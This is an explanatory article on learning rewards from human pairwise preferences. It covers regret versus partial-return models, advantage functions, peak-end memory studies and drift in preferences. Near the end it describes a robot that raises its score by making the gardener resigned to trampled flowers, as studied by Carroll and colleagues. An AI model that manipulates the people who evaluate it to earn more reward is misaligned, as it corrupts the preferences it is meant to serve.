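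*Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Markov decision contest, a model that allows cycles. The model replaces the reward for each state and action with a margin M(x, y), which measures how strongly the evaluator prefers the state-action pair x to the pair y, with M(y, x) = −M(x, y). An ordinary reward is the special case M(x, y) = u(x) − u(y), in which M(x, z) always equals M(x, y) + M(y, z).

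The model compares two policies by drawing a state-action pair from the long-run behaviour of each and averaging the margin. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a positive average margin against it. If the robot crosses the garden repeatedly and choosing a route counts as a single action, the optimal policy takes routes A, B and E a third of the time each, because any fixed route would lose the vote to one of the others.

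Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that an optimal policy of this kind always exists in finite problems, provided that every fixed policy eventually settles into a single group of recurring states. The optimal policy may need to choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. A linear program can find this policy. With 25 states and four actions, there are about a quadrillion policies that always take the same action in the same state, but the program has only 126 variables and 226 constraints.

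They also tested an approximate algorithm on 13 simulated control tasks, most of them with up to 2,048 steps. Eleven tasks used ordinary rewards, and two used preferences that could form cycles. In 12 of the 13, either the algorithm learned more efficiently than an earlier method or the two methods' confidence intervals for efficiency overlapped. Overlapping intervals don't establish an improvement, so this result doesn't fully support their conclusion that the algorithm was significantly more efficient.

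When preference cycles are weak, a single score may still approximate the preferences well. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) measures how far pairwise preferences are from being differences between scores. If this distance is small, reinforcement learning from human feedback is a natural baseline, and to a first approximation, two methods that work directly with pairwise preferences differ from it in the same way.

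A Markov decision contest drops the assumption of a single utility but keeps many of the others. It uses the same margins at every time step and averages them regardless of what happened earlier. To represent the gardener who minds only the first footprint, the state would therefore still have to record whether the bed is already ruined.

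## Do people's preferences fit a stationary utility?

The axioms describe which preferences a stationary utility can represent, but only experiments can show whether people have such preferences. Each part of the assumption needs its own evidence. Evaluators may not judge a trajectory by adding up the values of its steps, earlier steps may change how much they value later ones, and their standards may shift while the learner gathers data.

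### Partial return or regret?

Most preference learners assume that evaluators compare clips by partial return. The alternative in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* is that they compare them by regret, the total shortfall of the actions from the best available ones. Write V\*(s) for the total utility that the best policy would collect from state s onwards. With Q\*(s, a), as before, for the total if the first action is a, the regret of a segment σ is

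$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big],$$

and the probability of choosing one segment over another is the logistic function of the difference in regret. If chance plays no part, the values of the states in the middle cancel, which leaves

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_0)-\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}u(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_n)\Big).$$

Regret therefore includes the partial return, but it also depends on how good the situation was at the start and end of the clip.

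Suppose every step has a reward of −1 and a robot is six steps from the gate. In one clip it takes two steps towards the gate, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial return model predicts that evaluators will choose each equally often. The regret is −6 − (−2 − 4) = 0 for the first clip and −6 − (−2 − 8) = 4 for the second, so the regret model predicts that evaluators will choose the first 98% of the time.

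The two models agree when both trajectories start in the same state and run to the end of the task without any chance events. The four garden routes meet these conditions, so the gardener's ranking of them can't show which model is right. To find out, we can use preferences between clips that stop partway through the task.

The researchers tested both models on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers learned to drive a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars and hitting a sheep cost 50. An ordinary move cost 1 and a move over brick cost 2, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers excluded people who failed a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

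The researchers had taught the workers the utility of every step, so they could calculate what each model predicted. They measured fit by logistic loss, where lower is better and a coin toss scores 0.69. Partial return scored 0.62 and regret 0.57, which means the partial return model gave the workers' answers a typical probability of about 54%, and the regret model about 57%. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers with much confidence.

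Another analysis gives stronger evidence against partial return. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, the workers' answers still correlated with how much the van's position had improved (rank correlation about 0.3), so the workers were using information that partial return leaves out.

Both models always led to near-optimal driving with about 180 answers or more, but the regret model did so more often with batches of about 20 to 90. The researchers had selected some of the pairs solely to help the partial return model, which did worse than random driving without them. On the other hand, the instructions gave the goal as maximizing the van's financial outcome, which may have encouraged workers to think about where the van would end up.

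*Residual Reward Models* (2025) provides a little more evidence against partial return. Five volunteers compared clips of robots on a screen that also displayed each clip's total reward. In one kind of comparison, most of them still chose the clip with the lower total, because a movement can score well but look clumsy or indirect. This result doesn't specifically support regret, and five people is a very small sample.

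Some researchers avoid the disagreement by changing what evaluators compare. The simulated evaluators in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compare complete trajectories, for which the two models can coincide. This makes it harder for the learner to identify which step made the difference. The model in *SP3O* falls between the two. It assumes that evaluators extrapolate from what they have watched to what will probably happen next, but it requires less of them than the regret model does.

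None of this evidence counts against a stationary utility itself. The regret model calculates V\* and Q\* from a fixed step utility u, and the partial return model calculates its sums from one too. The models differ in how they assume people turn that utility into an answer.

### Luck and mistaken beliefs

When outcomes depend on chance, a good decision can turn out worse than a bad one. Suppose the robot can reach the gate through two muddy steps or across a narrow plank. It falls off the plank half the time and lands on two flowers. The gardener's penalties are 3 for each flower and 1 for each muddy step, so the muddy path is worth −2 and the plank is worth −3 on average. In one clip the robot takes the muddy path, and in another it crosses the plank without falling.

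In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways to judge these clips. One of them, the "change in expected return", adds the clip's partial return to the value of its last state and subtracts the value of its first.

| Measure | Through the mud | Lucky plank crossing | Better clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | 0 | Plank |
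| Change in expected return | 0 | 2 | Plank |
| Regret (lower is better) | 0 | 1 | Mud |

An evaluator who judges outcomes will choose the plank, while one who judges decisions will choose the mud. The delivery study couldn't tell the two evaluators apart because nothing on its grid happened by chance.

The regret model assumes that evaluators know the best actions, so an evaluator's false belief can mislead the learner. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a robot that has to reach a treasure on a grid. In one clip it moves left to the edge, and in a longer one it moves right towards the treasure. An evaluator who wrongly believes that the left edge wraps around to the right will prefer the first clip. A learner that uses the regret model and the true layout can explain this preference only by inferring a large reward at the left edge.

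Their alternative is the bootstrapped return, the partial return plus V(s_n), where V(s_n) is the return the evaluator expects after the last state. The learner fits u and V together, so V captures the false belief about the edge without distorting u. The evaluator's preferences must meet two axioms. A reward function must represent their preferences over entire futures, and they must prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following from it. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under these axioms, if u and V together reproduce all the comparisons, u represents the preferences over futures.

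Assuming bootstrapped return is also safer than assuming partial return. A learner that assumes bootstrapped return still finds a suitable reward if people judge by partial return, but one that assumes partial return can find a bad reward if people judge by bootstrapped return. Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on simulated choices, so the evidence that people judge by bootstrapped return is indirect.

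### Mistaking advantage for reward

If people judge by regret, the many systems that fit partial returns are learning something other than a reward function. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, identify it as the optimal advantage function,

$$A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s).$$

The optimal advantage function, A\*, is zero for the best action in a state and negative for every other action. The regret of a clip is the negative of the sum of A\* over the clip. If people prefer clips with less regret, an algorithm that fits a function whose sums explain their answers will therefore learn A\*, even though its designer will call the result a reward.

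The mistake doesn't change the best policy if the highest score in every state is zero. No policy can then collect a total above zero, and a policy that always takes a zero-scoring action collects exactly zero. The exact advantage function has this property. It is also the true utility after potential shaping, with V\* as the potential. This shaping makes learning easier because the best action in each state is the one with the highest immediate score. In simulations, a standard learning algorithm needed less practice with the advantage function than with the true reward.

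However, a fitted function has errors, including in the constant added to every step, which comparisons between trajectories of equal length can't determine. For example, the robot gets a reward of −1 per step on its way to the gate. A step towards the gate has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −2, so stepping away and back loses 2. If the learner overestimates every step's advantage by more than 1, stepping away and back gains utility, and without discounting the robot will never go through the gate.

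Knox and colleagues checked how often such errors mattered in 1,080 learning runs on small grids, using simulated answers based on regret. They compared a policy that treated the fitted function as a reward with one that simply took the highest-scoring action in each state. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which policy would do better by checking whether the best loop had a positive total and whether the optimal policy finished the task. Including clips that continue past the end of the task, with zero reward for the extra steps, brought the highest scores closer to zero but didn't hold them at zero.

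*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a much less reassuring example. A machine spends most of its time in a common state worth 0. From there it can reach a stepping stone worth -1, then a goal worth, say, 20, after which it returns to the common state. If leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average, the best policy earns 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step.

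An evaluator will like clips that reach the stepping stone, because the goal comes next. If the learner compares single moves and fits a utility that depends only on the state, it wrongly counts the evaluator's anticipation as reward and values the stepping stone 18.6 above the common state. Because the machine can stay on the stepping stone, it does so forever and loses 1 at every step, which is the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing even a little of the value into the reward has this effect if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to return to.

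The two results are compatible because the learners fit different kinds of function. An advantage function scores actions, so it can score staying on the stepping stone below moving on. A utility function that depends only on states can't distinguish staying from moving on, and it rewards the machine for being on the stepping stone. The safety of fitting sums therefore depends partly on the form of u and partly on whether the environment has stepping stones where a machine can linger.

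The regret interpretation also resolves an apparent problem in how chatbots are trained. Standard methods learn a score for each response and then choose responses as though later turns of the conversation didn't matter. This is short-sighted if the score is a reward. But if the score is an advantage, as Knox and colleagues propose, it already accounts for later turns, so choosing the highest-scoring response is correct.

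### How people remember an episode

Psychologists began testing whether people judge an experience by adding up its moments well before researchers trained robots on comparisons. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) describe a rule called "temporal monotonicity", under which adding moments of misery to an experience makes it worse overall and adding moments of pleasure makes it better. Any sum of step utilities obeys this rule.

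*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) showed that people's preferences do not always fit a stationary utility. In one trial, 32 male students held one hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In another, they held the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. When the students chose which trial to repeat, 22 picked the longer one. In a replication without moment-by-moment ratings, 24 of 37 did.

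The students rated their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. Their ratings averaged about 8.4 after 60 seconds in both trials, then fell by an average of 2.65 in the last 30 seconds of the longer trial. Adding up discomfort over time makes the longer trial worse, because those 30 seconds still hurt. Averaging the worst and last moments gives about 8.4 for the short trial and 7 for the long one, which matches the majority's choice of the longer trial. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the longer trial, while the other 11 students split almost evenly.

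The same pattern appears when people judge someone else's experience, which is closer to an evaluator's job. Kahneman and colleagues describe an earlier study in which participants read another person's discomfort ratings, taken every five minutes. Participants judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although it is the same series with five more minutes of discomfort added. In a study of colonoscopies, doctors' and nurses' judgments of a patient's discomfort also tracked discomfort at the worst and final moments and were unrelated to the procedure's length.

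Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested the effect in a randomized trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for up to three minutes at the end, which prolonged the procedure but made its final moments less painful. These patients rated the whole experience as less unpleasant, at 4.4 out of 10 compared with 4.9 for the others. They were also somewhat more likely to return for another colonoscopy (53% against 48%), but the difference was statistically significant only after adjustment for medical history and findings.

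Patients' ratings in the trial correlated more strongly with average pain (0.56) than with the worst moment (0.44) or the final minutes (0.33), which also complicates the idea that people remember only the peak and the end. The correlation with duration was only 0.10. *Mental effort and discomfort* used a demanding mental task and found that the average, peak and end each helped predict remembered discomfort, while the total did not.

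A meta-analysis by Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, found that the combined effect of peak and end was large, robust and stronger than the effect of duration. This may not hold in ordinary life. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites a three-country study in which people's duration-weighted average feeling over a day best predicted how they judged it, and they largely ignored how it ended. It also cites evidence that peak and end effects weaken when people make the judgment several weeks later.

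Averaging is harmless when all clips have the same length, because the average then ranks them in the same order as the sum. When lengths differ, it can mislead a preference learner. For example, a gardener who averages would rate a ten-step clip with four muddy steps above a five-step clip with four muddy steps. A learner that assumes the gardener sums would conclude that the five extra plain steps were good in themselves, and the robot might start taking detours.

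When people give extra weight to the end of a trajectory, their preferences can conflict with a summed utility even if all the trajectories are the same length. Suppose the robot tramples one flower on a five-step route and otherwise stays on plain ground. The sum is −3 no matter when it tramples the flower. A gardener who averages the worst and last moments would rate the route at −1.5 if the robot tramples the flower early and −3 if it does so on the last step.

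These experiments don't show that evaluators judge short robot clips in the same way. Most of them tested memories of pain that had lasted minutes, while an evaluator can watch two clips of a few seconds and replay them. It is also unclear whether a learner should copy the pattern, because one that fitted these answers perfectly would learn to give people more pain. Kahneman and colleagues considered the choice of the longer trial a mistake, and doubted that anyone would keep a hand in the water after 60 seconds if offered a dry towel.

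### Utilities with a memory

Machine-learning researchers have accounted for the effect of history by letting the fitted utility depend on it. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) treats a trajectory as a bag of steps with one label for the whole bag. Its networks carried a memory from step to step and could reconstruct rewards that depended on earlier events. The labels came from rewards the researchers had defined, so the results show that such utilities can be learned but don't show whether people have them.

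*Preference Transformer* (2023) used comparisons by real people on simulated control tasks. Its model, which had history-dependent rewards and learned weights, solved tasks on which earlier methods failed. But *Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) reported competitive results with a simpler method whose rewards didn't depend on history. The more complex model's advantage may therefore have come partly from other differences in how the methods learned.

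Even a clear improvement in prediction could have several explanations. The evaluator may care about the past for its own sake, like the gardener who minds only the first footprint. The recorded state may omit something visible in the clip, such as whether the robot has already knocked over a pot. Or the evaluator may be using earlier movements to guess what the robot will do next. In that case, the memory improves the model of the evaluator's expectations but provides no information about their values.

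A comparison could help to separate these explanations. The gardener could compare a step on a flower with a step in mud, both before and after the robot has trampled a flower. If the preference reverses, the designer can add the condition of the bed to the state and check whether the rest of the history still improves prediction. If the rest of the history doesn't help, the state was missing a fact. This matters for transfer because a recorded fact such as "bed already ruined" also makes sense in another garden, whereas a network's memory of complete clips may not.

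### When the standard moves

When a learner's estimate stops fitting new answers, the estimate may have been wrong, the gardener may have changed their mind, or the robot may have caused that change.

People can also change their answers without changing their values. Treiman and colleagues, as cited by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, found that annotators often adjust their answers when they believe the answers will train a system. They sometimes override their own judgment to teach the system the norms they think it should have.

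One method for handling drift gives old answers less weight. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) does this for language models with a single parameter that reduces the weight of each comparison exponentially with its age. Suppose the gardener prefers B to D on Monday, then replants the bed and so prefers D to B on Friday. With equal weights, the logistic fit gives B a 50% chance of being preferred. If answers lose half their weight each day, Monday's answer counts for 1/16 as much as Friday's, and the chance falls to 6%.

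The drawback is that answers that are still valid lose weight too. If the learner receives one answer a day and halves the weights daily, the total weight never exceeds that of two fresh answers. If the weights fall by only 10% a day, the total can approach ten, but Monday's answer still keeps B at 40% on Friday. The right rate depends on how fast the gardener's values are changing, which is unknown.

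Forgetting doesn't help when the robot itself changes the gardener. Suppose the gardener sees the robot take route C once, over three flowers, and becomes so resigned that the penalty for a flower falls from 3 to 1. Route B then scores −1 per crossing, compared with −2 for A. Over nine crossings, a robot that always takes A scores −18. If each crossing is scored by the gardener's values at the time, a robot that takes C once and then B eight times scores −9 − 8 = −17. The robot gets a higher score by making the gardener resigned, although its total by the gardener's original values is −33.

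*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Carroll and colleagues, analyses this kind of problem and shows that methods which assume fixed preferences can implicitly reward a system for influencing people in ways they may not want. A shorter planning horizon can help. In the garden, for example, the trick isn't worthwhile over fewer than eight crossings. But a short horizon also prevents useful planning.

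The robot could instead keep judging by the gardener's original values, but then it would ignore a gardener who had good reasons to change their mind. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what a system should aim for when preferences can change. Each one either allowed some undesirable influence on those preferences or was too cautious, and the researchers suspect that no straightforward solution exists.

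### Why keep the sum?

Partial return has the advantage of being much easier to fit than regret. V\* and Q\* depend on the utility, so a learner that assumes regret has to solve the planning problem again whenever it adjusts u. For the delivery task, the researchers avoided this by computing the feature totals of a set of policies in advance and using the best of them to approximate V\* and Q\*. Fitting was still slower than with partial return, and the loss was unstable during training. They expected suitable policies to be hard to choose in complex tasks.

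The practical results also partly favour the defenders. In the delivery study, a few hundred answers were enough for either model to produce near-optimal driving. The later work on advantage functions explains why the wrong model often succeeds. Knox and colleagues still caution against relying on the wrong model, because it often gives a machine an arbitrary tendency to finish a task or to avoid finishing it.

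Whether additive utilities transfer better depends on how evaluators judge clips. The learner recovers a penalty for mud that applies in any garden only if evaluators judge each clip by its summed utility. If they judge by regret, the fitted function contains advantages, which depend on the layout of the garden shown in the clips. That function would still be additive and stationary, but it would fail at the rebuilt junction because it would penalize the turn instead of the mud.

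### Training evaluators to fit the model

A designer can try to change how people answer instead of changing the model to fit them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this in experiments on the delivery task and variants of it. They aimed to change how people used their utility to compare clips, without changing the utility itself. Some participants saw each clip's partial return or regret on the screen, some learned beforehand how to calculate it, and others only answered a differently worded question.

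| Change | Target model | People (changed / control) | Answers closer to the target? | Better learned behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number on screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Number on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same task | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Training, same task | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, new task | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
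| Training, new task | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| New question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |
| New question, chance events | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Yes |
| New question, chance events | Regret | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Mixed |

Displaying the numbers worked, but in practice nobody can sum a utility that the learner has yet to discover. Training people is more realistic, and it moved answers towards both models on the task where people had learned the method. On a new task with a spaceship, only the training in partial return still had a measurable effect. The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning new rules tired people out. But the untrained group's answers were already closer to regret than the trained group's were to partial return, so training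 in regret also had less room to improve them.

Asking people "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved their answers slightly towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. The researchers also asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" on a version of the grid with tunnels that led to random places. They meant this question to make people consider outcomes, but it moved answers significantly towards regret.

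The statistical tests compared individual answers, dozens from each person, but each group had only nine or ten people, so how others would respond remains very uncertain. The paper also overstates its results when it concludes that all the training led to better reward functions. Training people in partial return on the original task made the learned behaviour worse, even though their answers fitted the model better. The researchers attribute this to the model's identifiability problems, which more faithful answers don't solve.

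The researchers also suggest collecting answers to several kinds of question and fitting a separate model to each kind. For example, a person can prefer winning a lottery to losing it when judging outcomes, but call buying the ticket a bad idea when judging decisions. A learner would know more about the person's utility from both kinds of answer than from either alone.
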